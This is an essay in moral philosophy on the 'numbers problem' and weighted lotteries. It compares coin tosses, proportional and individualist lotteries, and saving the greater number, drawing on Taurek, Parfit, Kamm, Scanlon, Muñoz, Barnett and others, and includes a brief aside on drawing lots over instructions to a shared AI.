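# Weighted lotteries: should larger groups or stronger claims get larger chances?

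## What is the problem of the few and the many, and what are the rival answers?

A weighted lottery deliberately gives some people or groups a larger chance than others. Moral philosophers have proposed such lotteries as an answer to the numbers problem, which is what to do when you can save either a larger or a smaller group of people, but not both. It seems obvious to many people that you should save the larger group. Taurek (1977) began the modern debate by denying this in *Should the Numbers Count?* and suggesting a coin toss. A weighted lottery is a middle course that gives everyone some chance of rescue and members of a larger group a larger chance.

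### The rescue case

Taurek took his case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. You have a supply of a drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, whom Taurek calls David, needs the whole supply. The other five need only a fifth of it each, so you can save either David or the five.

The case isolates the question of numbers only if nothing else distinguishes the people, and Taurek spells out what this requires. David must not be about to discover a wonder drug or negotiate a lasting peace, since his death would then be a serious loss to many other people. You must not have promised anyone the drug they need, or be anyone's parent or regular doctor. Nor should you care more about one of the six than about the rest. Finally, your own life must go equally well whichever way you choose. (Early in the paper David is your friend, because Taurek is asking whether you may favour a friend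 over five strangers. He later makes all six strangers. Parfit's critical reply, *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), simply describes David as a stranger.)

Taurek makes two further simplifications that matter later. He leaves out the option of saving nobody, although he does not argue that it would be wrong. He also assumes that the two groups have no members in common. Robert Schwartz had pressed him about choices in which one option helps A alone, another helps A and B, and a third helps only C. This is an overlap case, meaning that at least one person belongs to more than one of the groups you could save. Taurek mentions the difficulty in a footnote but does not pursue it.

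Other writers use different examples with the same structure. Walden (2014), in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, puts three castaways on one island and two on another, with a boat that can reach only one island before a monster kills everyone left in the bay. The drug example makes it slightly clearer why the choice is all or nothing for David, since a fifth of the supply would do him no good.

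### Claims, groups and two kinds of fairness

Much of the later literature describes the six people as having claims. Hausman (2022), in *Constrained Fairness in Distribution*, takes his definition from the philosophers John Broome and Gerard Vong. A person has a claim on an agent to a good if and only if the agent has a *pro tanto* duty to provide that person with the good. A *pro tanto* duty has real weight, but other considerations can outweigh it. The agent owes this duty to the particular person, which distinguishes a claim from a general reason to do good. If David were about to discover his wonder drug, you would have an extra reason to save him, for the sake of future patients, but his own claim would be no stronger.

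Taurek uses "claim" differently. When he writes that none of the five has a legitimate claim on the drug, he means that none has a right to demand it. All six people can have claims in Broome's sense without any of them having that right. It isn't clear that Taurek would grant them even these weaker claims, since he leaves open whether it would be wrong to save nobody. Most writers who defend lotteries do grant them, and they take the six claims in the drug case to be equally strong because each person stands to lose the same thing.

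An outcome group is a set of people who would all benefit from one of the available choices. In the drug case, David is one outcome group and the five are another. Strictly speaking, any three of the five also form a group, because you could hand out three of the five doses and waste the rest. Hausman considers it unfair and inefficient to give any chance to a group that is part of a larger one you could save instead, and the examples below leave such groups out.

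With *n* equal claimants, each person's baseline chance is 1/*n*, an equal share of the draw. In the drug case it is one sixth. A person's actual chance of survival may be higher or lower, depending on how the rescuer uses the shares. Some procedures don't use baseline chances at all.

Vong distinguishes two kinds of fairness. Comparative fairness concerns how a person's claim fares relative to the claims of others, while absolute fairness concerns how many claims the agent satisfies, and how fully. In Hausman's example, you give everyone half of what they have a claim to when you could have given everyone all of it, which is comparatively fair but absolutely unfair. Pouring the drug down the sink would be an extreme case, because all six people would die but none would be treated worse than the others.

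One can reasonably doubt whether the absolute kind is *fairness*. In *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024) tell readers who dislike the label to substitute "greater number criterion", since the choice makes no difference to the cases they discuss. Hausman also has doubts, and suspects that the two kinds rest on different moral grounds.

The disagreement about the comparative kind is less verbal. It concerns how to treat six equal claims equally when a rescue can't be divided into six equal parts. Broome, whom Hausman follows here, thinks the claimants must have equal chances of getting the good. Vong thinks that equal claimants may have unequal chances. In the passage that Tank and colleagues quote, he requires that each of them have an equal positive impact on the procedure that selects the group. A coin toss between David and the five meets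 Broome's standard, while the two lotteries that give the five a larger chance meet Vong's.

### Four procedures

Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, states the four main answers as instructions to a rescuer. The instructions depend on how many people the rescuer *believes* are in each group, because a rescuer can act only on beliefs. Each instruction applies only when other things are equal.

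One answer is to save the greater number. The rescuer saves the outcome group with the most people, or one of the largest groups if there is a tie. Chance plays no part unless the rescuer uses it to break the tie.

One answer is to hold an equal-chance lottery, which gives each group the same chance of being rescued, whatever its size. With two groups, a coin toss decides whether the five get the drug or David does. Walden calls this an "island lottery", because each island gets one lot however many people are on it. Taurek says he himself would toss the coin even with fifty people on one side and one on the other, though Walden points out that he nowhere says it is the only acceptable course. As Bradley reconstructs it, the principle behind the toss is that each person should have the greatest chance of survival that everyone else can have too. Each person therefore gets a chance of one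 half, rather than some smaller chance that all six could equally share.

One answer is to hold a proportional lottery, in which each group gets a chance equal to its share of all the claimants, and to rescue the group that wins. One way to reach these chances is by pooling, or adding together the baseline chances of the people who can be saved together. The five then have a five-sixths chance and David has one sixth. An ordinary die could settle it, with David getting the drug on a one and the five getting it on any other number. Frances Kamm gave this lottery its best-known form and called it the "procedure of proportional chances". Hirose (2007) discusses it under that name in *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases*.

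In an individualist lottery, you draw one person, with equal chances for all, then save that person and everyone else you can save along with them. Jens Timmermann proposed this in 2004, and Walden calls it a "people lottery". You can use the same die, but now each of the six people has their own number. If the four comes up and belongs to one of the five, you set out to save *her*. She needs only a fifth of the drug, so you save her four companions as well. If David's number comes up, you give him the whole drug, and nothing remains for the others. You never assign a chance to a group, but the five all survive if any one of their numbers comes up.

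When the groups are separate, the proportional and individualist lotteries therefore give the same chances. The two are still worth distinguishing from the start, because their defenders give different accounts of what the rescuer is doing. Whether they give different chances in other cases is a question for later.

Tank and colleagues count Timmermann's proposal among the weighted lotteries, even though the draw treats all six people alike. The category is wider than these two procedures. Hirose defines a lottery between one stranger and a group as weighted if the group has a strictly greater chance, so draws at 51 to 49 and 99 to 1 would both qualify. Walden remarks that one can devise a procedure to match any distribution of chances. Proportional chances are a salient choice from that range, but someone who favours weighting still has to explain why the weights should be exactly proportional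 to the number of people in each group.

### Five against one

The table applies each procedure to the drug case. "Expected survivors" is the average number of people who would live if rescuers faced the same choice many times. The last column shows that figure divided by five, the most people rescuers could save. Tank and colleagues suggest this ratio as the measure of absolute fairness.

| Procedure | Chance for each of the five | Chance for David | Expected survivors | Share of the maximum |
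|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Equal-chance lottery | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Proportional lottery | 5/6 | 1/6 | 4.33 | 0.87 |
| Individualist lottery | 5/6 | 1/6 | 4.33 | 0.87 |

The coin toss gives ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3 expected survivors. Either of the other two lotteries gives 5/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 1 = 26/6, or about 4.33. These are averages, and any single rescue leaves either five survivors or one. Under the weighted draws, the rescuer accepts a one-in-six chance that David lives and the other five die.

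The calculation generalises easily. Let the two groups now have *n* and *m* members, with *n* at least as large as *m*. There are *n* + *m* claimants, so each baseline chance is 1/(*n* + *m*), and the groups' pooled chances are *n*/(*n* + *m*) and *m*/(*n* + *m*). If the larger group wins, *n* people live; if the smaller wins, *m* do. Multiplying each chance by the number of people who then live, and adding, we get

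expected survivors = (*n*² + *m*²)/(*n* + *m*).

The expected number of survivors is (*n* + *m*)/2 under the coin toss and *n* under saving the greater number. The proportional lottery is expected to save (*n* − *m*)²/(2(*n* + *m*)) more people than the coin toss, a difference that is zero when the groups are equal and small when they are close in size. In Walden's case of three against two, the expected number of survivors is 2.6 under the proportional lottery, 2.5 under the coin toss and 3 under saving the greater number. In Taurek's case of fifty against one, the figures are about 49.04, 25.5 and 50.

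On average, the proportional lottery saves *m*(*n* − *m*)/(*n* + *m*) fewer lives than saving the greater number. This expected loss is always less than *m*, the size of the smaller group, so it is less than one life when one person stands against any number of others. The individualist lottery has the same expected loss.

That limit holds only for two groups. With more separate groups, the formula is still to square the size of each group, add the squares, and divide by the total number of claimants. Tank and colleagues describe a case with 1,500 claimants, in which you can save either a single group of 500 or any one of 500 separate pairs. The large group contains a third of the claimants, so it gets a one-in-three chance. By the formula, the expected number of survivors is 168, although you could have saved 500 for certain. An equal-chance lottery among the 501 groups would save only about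 three people on average.

### A draw for control of a shared AI

The same question arises when many people have to live with one AI system, a shared AI, and disagree about what it should do. Suppose it can follow only one set of instructions, and a draw decides whose. People who want the same instructions then win or lose together, as the five do with the drug, so each camp is in effect an outcome group. A coin toss between two camps would give a camp of ten the same chance as a camp of ten thousand. Random dictatorship, a rule that draws one person and adopts that person's favourite option for everyone, would give each camp a chance equal to its share of the population, much as the individualist lottery does. The parallel with the drug case is imperfect, because there everyone stands to lose their life and the groups are obvious. People who share an AI may have very different stakes in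 what it does, may have contributed unequally to building it, and can split one camp into two if the rules reward that. Whoever designs the draw has to decide which of these differences, if any, should change a person's chance.

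## Why did Taurek think the numbers should not count, and has he been answered?

Taurek defends two claims. His negative claim is that you have no duty to save five strangers rather than one merely because there are more of them. His positive claim is that a coin toss best expresses equal concern for all six. Anyone who wants a lottery between groups of different sizes has to accept the negative claim, since a duty to save the five would rule out a lottery, but they can reject the positive one. Cohen's *Don't Count on Taurek* (2014) separates three positions. Numbers "fully count" if you ought to save the larger group, "partly count" if you ought to give it a larger chance, as in a weighted lottery, and "don't count" if you may give both groups the same chance.

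### Worse for whom?

Suppose that David owns a drug and needs all of it, and that five strangers ask him to give it up. Taurek thinks David may keep it without wronging any of them, because none of them has a right to it. Now suppose the drug is yours. Taurek argues that if David may save himself, you may save him too. He holds more generally that if someone may spare himself a loss rather than spare another person a different loss, a third party with no special obligations may make the same choice.

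Taurek accepts an awkward consequence of this principle. Many people think you needn't give up your own arm to save a stranger's life. If they are right, the principle implies that you may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, even if you would lose nothing by helping either one.

Taurek also argues from friendship. Many people think you may save your friend David rather than five strangers. But if five deaths were so much worse than one that you had a duty to save the five, it is hard to see how merely liking David could cancel that duty. If you had promised the drug to the five, or if you were an army doctor and they were your soldiers, liking David would not release you from your duty to them. Taurek infers that without such a promise or role, you have no duty to save the five.

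People usually justify the duty to save the larger number by saying that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asks *for whom* they are worse. They are worse for each of the five, but David's own death is worse for him. Taurek won't call either outcome worse in itself, because he thinks everyone, including David, ought then to prefer the better one, and he sees nothing morally deficient in David's preferring to live.

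Taurek also refuses to add up the losses. No one suffers more than one death, and the deaths of four others don't increase what any of the five loses. Similarly, many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five rather than one, because the five together are worth more to him. With people, he cares about what each stands to lose from their own point of view. He therefore compares David's loss with each other person's loss separately, and finds that David's is just as great.

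Taurek would toss a coin because he has equal concern for all six people and no reason to prefer either group. But if there is no reason to prefer either group, simply picking one seems permissible too. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, reads Taurek as allowing this. On this reading, the toss best expresses equal concern, but it is neither required nor morally better than saving a group outright. Barnett (2024), in *Save the Five*, calls people who think the toss is optional "simple Taurekians" and those who require a draw "randomizing Taurekians". He puts Timmermann's individualist lottery in the randomizing camp, even though it gives the five a larger chance.

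Taurek lets numbers matter in one setting. In his example, the people of a volcanic island buy an evacuation ship together, and none of them knows where an eruption will catch them. They could all agree to send the ship wherever most people are, because that policy gives each of them the best chance of rescue. The captain would then have a duty to follow it. But if most people live in the north and a few in the south, the southerners can see that the policy works against them. Taurek thinks they might hold out for equal shares in the ship's benefits, or for lower premiums.

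### Parfit's reply

Parfit answers the argument from David's drug by saying that some permissions are *agent-relative*. Each person may give priority to himself, but it doesn't follow that you may give David the same priority, since you would not be saving your own life. The same reply applies to friendship. Losing someone you love would be a terrible loss to you, which may explain why you needn't bear it for the sake of five strangers. But if David is only an acquaintance you like, Parfit thinks few people would agree that your preference releases you from saving the five.

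This seems to me a matter on which Parfit has the better of the argument.

Taurek gives no reason for thinking that such permissions can't be agent-relative, and without that assumption he can't infer what you may do from what David may do. But this objection doesn't affect his refusal to add up losses, which is a separate reason for denying that you must save the five.

Parfit finds that refusal hard to understand. Within one life, fifty headaches can involve more suffering than a single migraine, and Taurek says nothing against adding pains in that way. If fifty people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering as when one person has all fifty. The argument requires only that the headaches together might be as bad as a migraine, not that they are one. C. S. Lewis also denied that there are sums of suffering, and Parfit thinks Lewis confused the factual claim that more people's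 pain is not more pain with the moral claim that it matters no more. Parfit suggests that Taurek may mean only the moral claim.

Taurek held to his view in a reply to Parfit, published posthumously in 2021 in *Principles and Persons*, a volume on Parfit's legacy. He suspected that a sum of suffering across people was a "metaphysical fiction", and, as Muñoz notes, he had similar doubts about collective beauty, skill and talent. This doesn't seem to be his strongest argument. If three colleagues have headaches on Monday, there are three headaches, whether or not anyone feels all three. Taurek needs the moral claim that the total carries no weight, and he and Parfit simply disagree about that.

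The moral claim has some intuitive support. Taurek thinks it would be contemptible for a crowd to ask you to bear a serious pain so that each of them could avoid a lesser one. Parfit suggests that this may be because we want to help the person who would otherwise be worst off, or because a large harm gives someone a more urgent claim than any number of small harms do. Neither explanation applies to David and the five, who all stand to lose the same thing, so the crowd case doesn't show that numbers are irrelevant in theirs.

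Taurek ends his paper by denying that a policy of saving the larger number shows equal concern for everyone. Parfit replies: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." This is only a slogan without an argument for why the second sentence follows from the first.

### Breaking a tie

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon offer an argument against Taurek known as the balancing argument. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, uses a case in which Alan, Bob and Christine will die without some medicine, and each would lose thirty-odd years of good life. You can save either Alan or both Bob and Christine.

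If you can save only Alan or Bob, their claims balance and you may save either man. Now suppose that saving Bob would also save Christine. If you still treat the choice as a tie, you will act just as you would have without her, and she can complain that her life made no difference to your decision. According to this argument, counting her equally requires letting her break the tie.

Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that this brings in aggregation, which Scanlon had hoped to avoid. Compared one to one, Bob's and Christine's claims are each equal to Alan's. Christine's claim makes a difference only when it is combined with Bob's, so that two claims are weighed together against one. Cohen lists Doggett's paper among the critiques of such attempts to count people without combining their claims. The objection is a problem for anyone who insists on considering claims one by one, but it matters less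 to someone who is happy to combine equal claims and only wants to know whether the larger group should be saved.

One can also question the complaint itself, because Christine does make a difference on Taurek's view. Once she is there, it would be wrong to save Bob alone and waste her share of the medicine. But her presence can't create a duty to let Alan die.

Muñoz identifies the missing premise with two ideas from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual votes into a collective decision:

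- *Anonymity*: merely changing who has which preferences never changes the result.
- *Responsiveness*: if two options tie and one voter then shifts towards one of them, that option wins.

Majority rule is both anonymous and responsive. Under a unanimity rule, society prefers one option to another only if every voter does. That rule is anonymous, because everyone has the same veto, but it is not responsive. Muñoz thinks Taurek's view resembles the unanimity rule. Suppose David is in the north, while Elise and fifty others are in the south. For Taurek this is a tie, and it is still a tie if Elise moves north.

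Kamm's argument therefore needs Responsiveness, and Muñoz denies that equality requires it. Under a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, a vote of three to two is a tie, and so is a vote of two to three, so one voter switching sides changes nothing. Yet all the voters have equal power. He adds that under a unanimity rule anyone can turn a defeat into a tie by switching sides, and he asks why the power to break ties should matter more than the power to make them.

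Muñoz makes a persuasive point about what follows from equality, but he still finds Responsiveness plausible and describes Taurek's view as "bordering on incredible". Inspired by the last paragraph of Taurek's 2021 reply, he conjectures that no convincing argument from neutral premises will settle whether numbers count.

### The price of not counting

Kamm has another argument that doesn't start from a tie-breaker. Saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Bob alone, because it is better for Christine and worse for nobody. Saving Bob alone is as good as saving Alan, because the two outcomes differ only in who lives. So saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Alan.

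Muñoz replies that the two men's deaths may be "on a par" rather than exactly equal. Neither is worse, but they are bad in different ways, and you can't substitute one for the other in a comparison. Similarly, you might have no preference between a career in journalism and one in the arts, and still have none if journalism paid slightly more.

Muñoz (2022) points out in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* that this reply requires Taurek to give up the natural assumption that "at least as good as" is transitive. If the relation is transitive, then whenever one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. For Taurek, saving Bob alone is as good as saving Alan, and saving Alan is as good as saving Bob and Christine, but saving Bob alone is worse than saving both Bob and Christine.

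Weyma Lübbe tried to avoid the problem by ranking Bob's rescue below Alan's, arguing that saving Bob alone wastes medicine that could have saved Christine. Muñoz answers with a case in which three people need a third of the drug each and two others need half each. Saving only one of the three, only two of the three, or only one of the two would in each case waste medicine that could have saved someone else. Waste therefore can't be used to rank these options, and the inconsistency returns.

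His own suggestion is to score outcomes separately for each person. If the scores are listed in the order Alan, Bob, Christine, then saving Alan scores (1, 0, 0), saving Bob alone scores (0, 1, 0), and saving Bob and Christine scores (0, 1, 1). One outcome is better than another only if it scores higher for someone and lower for no one. This gives the rankings Taurek wants and shows that Taurek's view is coherent, but it doesn't show that goodness has this structure.

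Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* (2004), looks for problems with this skepticism in cases of unequal harm. In his case, as Cohen explains it, four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and you have three pills. A, B and C would each recover both arms with one pill and gain nothing from more. The fourth person, Susan, would recover one arm with one pill, both arms with two, and both arms and a leg with three.

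If Susan starts with all three pills, then each time you move one to someone else, she recovers one fewer limb and the other person recovers two, so each move looks like an improvement. After three moves, A, B and C have one pill each. But Susan could have recovered three limbs, and none of the others recovers more than two, so comparing people one by one favors giving all the pills back to her, which makes the preferences cyclic.

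Kirsten Meyer replies that all four people begin equally badly off and all face serious harms, so none has the stronger claim and you should give each a chance. Cohen doubts that this is a satisfactory general rule. If two people are about to fall into volcanoes and one would suffer far more, he thinks you should save that one, even though both harms are serious. He then builds an improved argument aimed at Taurek in particular. Otsuka's version assumes that you ought to prevent the more serious of two harms. Taurek can reject that version in a way other sceptics can't, because he had already denied this assumption in the case of the arm and the life.

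### Equal concern for the outcome

Equal concern may favour the larger group even if we don't add up losses. Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman imagine that you can send armour to an outpost with one soldier or to another with five, but not to both. You would protect all six if you could. Since you can't, they think you should come as close as possible to an equal distribution, which means protecting the five.

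The difficulty is how to measure closeness. Muñoz points out that if you count the differences between pairs of soldiers, there are five whichever outpost you choose. And if nobody gets armour, the distribution is perfectly equal.

Other measures give the answer that Hsieh and his colleagues want. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, depends on how the total is shared out. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same, towards 1, when one person has everything. Here it is 5/6 if you save the one and 1/6 if you save the five. So someone who shares Taurek's equal concern could apply it both to people's chances and to the final distribution. The coin toss makes the chances more equal, but saving the five makes the final distribution more equal.

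One attraction of this argument is that the balance shifts with the numbers. With one person against fifty, the coefficients are about 0.98 and 0.02, and a coin toss looks hard to defend. With 100 against 101, both are close to 0.5, and the case for equal chances might prevail. The argument would therefore lead Taurek to count numbers in some cases and toss a coin in others, without treating five deaths as one large loss.

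It still depends on a choice of measure that he doesn't have to make. Variance, another common measure of spread, is the same whichever group you save. Equal concern for six people doesn't seem to determine which measure to use, so Muñoz's doubt about arguments from equality applies here too.

### Rescue before you know who is where

Barnett once shared Muñoz's pessimism about finding neutral premises. He now thinks we can get most of the way with one premise, that you should improve one person's chance of survival if you can do so without affecting anyone else.

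He changes the rescue case slightly. Six people have numbers from 1 to 6. Yesterday someone rolled a die, and nobody knows the result. The person whose number came up will go to a small island, and the other five to a bigger one. You must decide now where to send the only rescue ship. On your evidence, each person has a 5/6 chance of survival if you send it to the bigger island and a 1/6 chance if you send it to the small one.

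Barnett's argument for choosing the bigger island begins with one person, Alex. One button saves Alex if the die showed a 1, and another saves him if it showed anything else. Clearly you should press the second. Now suppose you have such a pair of buttons for each of the six people, and each pair affects only that person. By the same reasoning, you should always press the button with a 5/6 chance of saving the person. Everyone then survives except the person whose number came up, just as if you had sent the ship to the bigger island.

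Barnett combines the six decisions into a single choice among 2⁶ = 64 plans, to meet the objection that six decisions are not the same as one. For any plan that gives someone a 1/6 chance, another plan gives that person 5/6 and leaves everyone else's chance unchanged. The premise therefore rules out every plan except the one that gives all six people 5/6.

A Taurekian can resist in two ways. The first, the "hard line", is to deny that you must save the five even here. A hard-liner might prefer a plan that gives one person the worse button, because it could save all six. That plan saves six if that person's number came up and four otherwise, an average of about 4.33, compared with a certain five. Barnett objects to cutting one person's chance so sharply just to tie their fate to the others'. The second way is to accept the duty when there are 64 plans but deny it when only the two original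 ones remain. But it would be odd if removing plans that nobody intended to use made the duty disappear.

The "soft line" is to accept the duty here but deny it once you know who is where. Barnett asks what you would need to know. Deciding to call the person on the small island "Sam" would teach you nothing important. Learning that she comes second in an alphabetical list, or even seeing her photograph, does not seem to help either. He allows that rich knowledge of people's lives might make a difference, an idea he takes from Caspar Hare. But then Taurek's view would apply only to people you know well yet care about no more than the others, and not to the strangers in the original case.

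The soft line may be slightly stronger than this suggests. Barnett assumes that only the rescuer's knowledge matters. In Taurek's island example, the southerners oppose the policy because they know where they live. Someone who knows she is on the small island won't accept that you gave her the best available chance. But if Alex has seen the die and can't tell you the result, you should surely still press the button with the better odds on your evidence. If so, what the stranger on the island knows doesn't obviously change what you ought to do.

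Barnett's argument is the most serious of these challenges, and it counts against weighted lotteries as well as coin tosses. In his case, a proportional lottery between the islands gives each person a chance of 5/6 × 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/6, or about 0.72. That is higher than the 0.5 from a coin toss, but lower than the 0.83 from sending the ship to the five without a lottery.

### What is left for a lottery

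Barnett's argument aside, a lottery would still need a positive justification if the balancing argument failed. Without a duty to save the many, you might simply pick a group, as the simple Taurekian allows. Taurek's justification for a lottery is that equal chances express equal concern. This supports a coin toss but not a larger chance for the larger group, because for Taurek the extra people add no reason to save it.

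If the balancing argument succeeds as Kamm intends, you should save the larger group outright, and a lottery is useful only when the groups are the same size. But Parfit grants that there is a case for tossing a coin even between David and the five, though he thinks the lives at stake outweigh it. Someone who gave equal chances more weight might toss a coin when the numbers are close. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* (2006), denies that we must choose once and for all between counting people and giving them equal chances.

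The case for weighted lotteries draws on part of the balancing argument. Kamm's complaint is that a person's preference doesn't count if the rescuer would proceed in the same way without it. A coin toss between Alan and the other two is open to this complaint because the rescuer would make the same toss if Christine weren't there. A proportional lottery avoids the complaint, since her arrival raises her group's chance from 1/2 to 2/3. Scanlon rejects this alternative, but the premise that everyone must make a difference doesn't rule it out. Responsiveness requires that one more person settle a tie, while a defender of weighted lotteries needs only the weaker claim that one more person should improve the group's chance.

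## Why give a larger group a larger chance?

Kamm introduced the procedure of proportional chances in a 1985 article, *Equal Treatment and Equal Chances*, and returned to it in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), a book about death, rescue and scarce organs. The main argument for the procedure builds on the idea that adding one more person to a group should improve the group's chance. It is doubtful that Kamm recommends the procedure, although people closely associate it with her.

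### Kamm's own verdict

Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, says that Kamm describes three procedures for choosing between five people and one, and that she considers all three fair. *Degrees of Fairness and Proportional Chances* (2009) credits her with several arguments for proportional chances, but names only Dan Brock and Jens Timmermann as explicitly endorsing them. Vong (2016), in *Against Always Benefiting the Greater Number*, lists her 1993 book among the theories on which you are morally required to help as many people as possible.

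These reports are compatible, because more than one procedure can be fair, and a procedure can be fair without being the one you ought to use. Kamm doesn't champion the lottery in her later writing either. In *Aggregation and Two Moral Methods* (2005), she describes her own arguments as arguments that numbers should count, but numbers count both in a weighted lottery and in saving the larger group outright. In a later article on health spending, *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*, she considers a choice between curing six people of one fatal disease and five people of another. Some think fairness requires giving each group a chance that reflects its numbers and its members' need, while others think it requires balancing one person against another and treating the six. She presents both views without claiming to settle which is right. The safest description is that Kamm has argued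 for the proportional lottery and counts it as fair, but does not hold that a rescuer must use it.

### Making a difference

The argument starts with the complaint that tossing a coin between saving Alan and saving both Bob and Christine ignores Christine. In a passage Brooks quotes, Scanlon says that people could reasonably reject a principle that gave her presence no moral weight in favour of saving her group.

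Kamm and Scanlon used this complaint in their balancing argument for saving the greater number. But that procedure is open to the complaint too. The table shows the larger group's chance of rescue as people arrive one at a time. (In the first row the groups are the same size, so the figure applies to either.)

| People in each group | Coin toss | Save the greater number | Proportional lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
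| One against one | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two against one | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Three against one | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Three against two | 50% | 100% | 60% |

If you save the greater number, Christine's arrival decides which group you save, but the next person to join her changes nothing. That person has little to complain about, since you will save them anyway. Someone who joins Alan when there are three on the other side has a stronger complaint. You save the three, just as you would have if Alan had been alone, and the newcomer dies. Under the proportional lottery, this newcomer raises Alan's chance from 25 to 40 per cent.

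Every such addition helps, whichever group it joins. Suppose there are *n* people altogether and *k* of them are in one group, with at least one person in the other, so that *k* < *n*. The group's chance is *k*/*n*. If one more person joins it, its chance becomes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), and the claim is that

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) > *k*/*n*.

Multiplying both sides by *n*(*n* + 1) gives *kn* + *n* > *kn* + *k*. Subtracting *kn* leaves *n* > *k*, which we assumed. The proof doesn't depend on which group is larger. The size of the increase is (*n* − *k*)/(*n*(*n* + 1)), so each further person who joins the same group adds less than the one before. Several arrivals can also leave the chances where they started, as when two against one becomes four against two, even though each arrival changes them.

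Scanlon could reply that a person can count without changing the result, because the second person beside Alan *would* have made a difference if there had been fewer people on the other side. Defenders of weighted lotteries answer that a Taurekian can say the same about Christine. If Bob hadn't been there, her arrival would have obliged the rescuer to toss a coin rather than save Alan. So the coin toss passes the test if a hypothetical difference is enough, and saving the greater number fails it if the difference must be actual.

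This is a good reply to the complaint as Scanlon states it, but it may not settle the matter. Someone who votes for the losing side in a landslide makes no difference to the result, but we don't usually conclude that the election failed to count their vote. A supporter of the greater number could add that, on their view, an extra person can decide the outcome between evenly matched groups of any size. Under the coin toss, an extra person makes a difference only by being the first in a group. The proportional lottery still satisfies the more demanding test, but it isn't obvious that equal respect requires meeting it. Adams argues that weighted lotteries themselves fail to treat everyone with equal respect.

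The argument also doesn't show that the chances should be *proportional*. If each group were weighted by the square of its size, two people would have an 80 per cent chance against one, and three would have 90 per cent, so each additional person would still make a difference. Proportionality follows from the further idea that each person should contribute the same amount, their baseline chance, to their group's chance. With squared weights, five people facing David would have a chance of 25/26, so each of them would contribute 5/26, while David would contribute only 1/26.

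### People who would otherwise have no chance

Members of the smaller group have a different complaint from the people whose presence the rescuer ignores. They have no chance at all if the rescuer simply saves the larger group. In her 1985 article, Kamm described equal claims as cancelling each other, which suggests that nothing is left of Alan's claim once it has been set against Bob's. She later admitted that the metaphor was misleading. If Alan's claim survives the comparison, he can ask what the rescuer has done for it.

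Vong thinks that fairness depends partly on people's chances, and not only on what they receive. In his example, a doctor could easily save two patients but rolls a die for each instead. She will operate on one patient only if his die shows a one, and on the other only if hers shows anything from one to five. Both get lucky and survive. Vong thinks the doctor still treated them unfairly, because their chances differed. The unequal chances are not the only problem in this example, since she would also have acted very badly by giving both patients a one-in-six chance when she could have saved them for certain. But the patient with the worse odds does seem to have an additional complaint.

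Hirose doubts that chances are the right thing to distribute. If you have two loaves and two hungry people, tossing one coin for both loaves gives them equal chances, but giving them one loaf each would obviously be fairer. Defenders of lotteries can accept that an even split is fairer here. A separate toss for each loaf would give a 50 per cent chance of an even split, and a raffle in which the first winner drops out would guarantee one. We can prefer the procedure with the fairer result whenever the good is divisible. The drug in Taurek's case isn't divisible in a way that helps David, so a chance may be the most a rescuer can offer everyone.

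The complaint seems stronger when most people have no chance of being saved. Vong imagines 100 people on twenty islands, with time to evacuate only one island before a typhoon. The largest island has eight inhabitants, five others have seven each, and the rest have between one and six. Always saving the largest group would give the other 92 people no chance. If 908 people lived on the largest island instead, the same 92 would still have no chance, but Vong thinks this would be less unfair because they would be a small minority.

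These two cases also differ in how many lives a lottery would lose on average. With eight people on the largest island, the expected number of survivors under a proportional lottery is 5.62, about 2.4 fewer than if the rescuer went straight to that island. With 908, the average loss is about 83 lives. Some of the difference in our reactions may come from this rather than from the size of the excluded minority. Still, a proportional lottery is hard to accept in the first case for anyone who finds it obvious that you should go to the island of eight, because it gives those eight an 8 per cent chance, only slightly more than the 7 per cent for each island of seven.

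### Has chance already done its work?

Scanlon accepts that a weighted lottery lets each person make a difference. He rejects it because he thinks that saving the greater number is a better procedure and that there is no reason at this point to "reshuffle the moral deck" by holding any kind of lottery. It isn't obvious why members of the smaller group should accept this, since any lottery would give them a better chance than saving the greater number does.

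Defenders of weighted lotteries have suggested that Scanlon, in talking of reshuffling, may be assuming that chance has already decided who is in which group. You can only reshuffle a deck that has already been shuffled.

Suppose David and four others are on a ship that breaks up in a storm. Four of them reach a lifeboat and one is left in the water, and each was equally likely to be the unlucky one. If rescuers always save the greater number, everyone had a 4/5 chance of survival before the ship broke up. If rescuers hold a proportional lottery, a person could survive either by reaching the lifeboat and winning with the four, or by being alone and winning alone. The chance of survival is therefore

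4/5 × 4/5 + 1/5 × 1/5 = 17/25, or 68 per cent.

Before the wreck, a policy of saving the greater number would give each of the five people an 80 per cent chance of being saved. A weighted lottery after the wreck would reduce that chance to 68 per cent, and a coin toss would reduce it to 50 per cent. All five would therefore have had the same reason to choose the policy beforehand. Barnett's islanders are in a similar position, although his rescuer has to choose before knowing who is where.

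Suppose instead that David is a fisherman who always sails alone, and that the other four are holidaymakers who only sail together. If both boats get into trouble, David has no chance under the policy of saving the greater number, and he knew this before he left the harbour. The proportional lottery would give him a 20 per cent chance. David never had a chance of being one of the holidaymakers, though we could imagine him choosing a policy without knowing who he is, as people do in John Rawls's thought experiment of the original position.

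Scanlon's reasonable response is to choose a general policy rather than one for boats. David may usually be alone at sea, but he might be one of many people in a burning building or needing a scarce medicine. Over his whole life, he may do better if rescuers save the larger group. Such a policy might also encourage people to travel in ways that make rescue more efficient.

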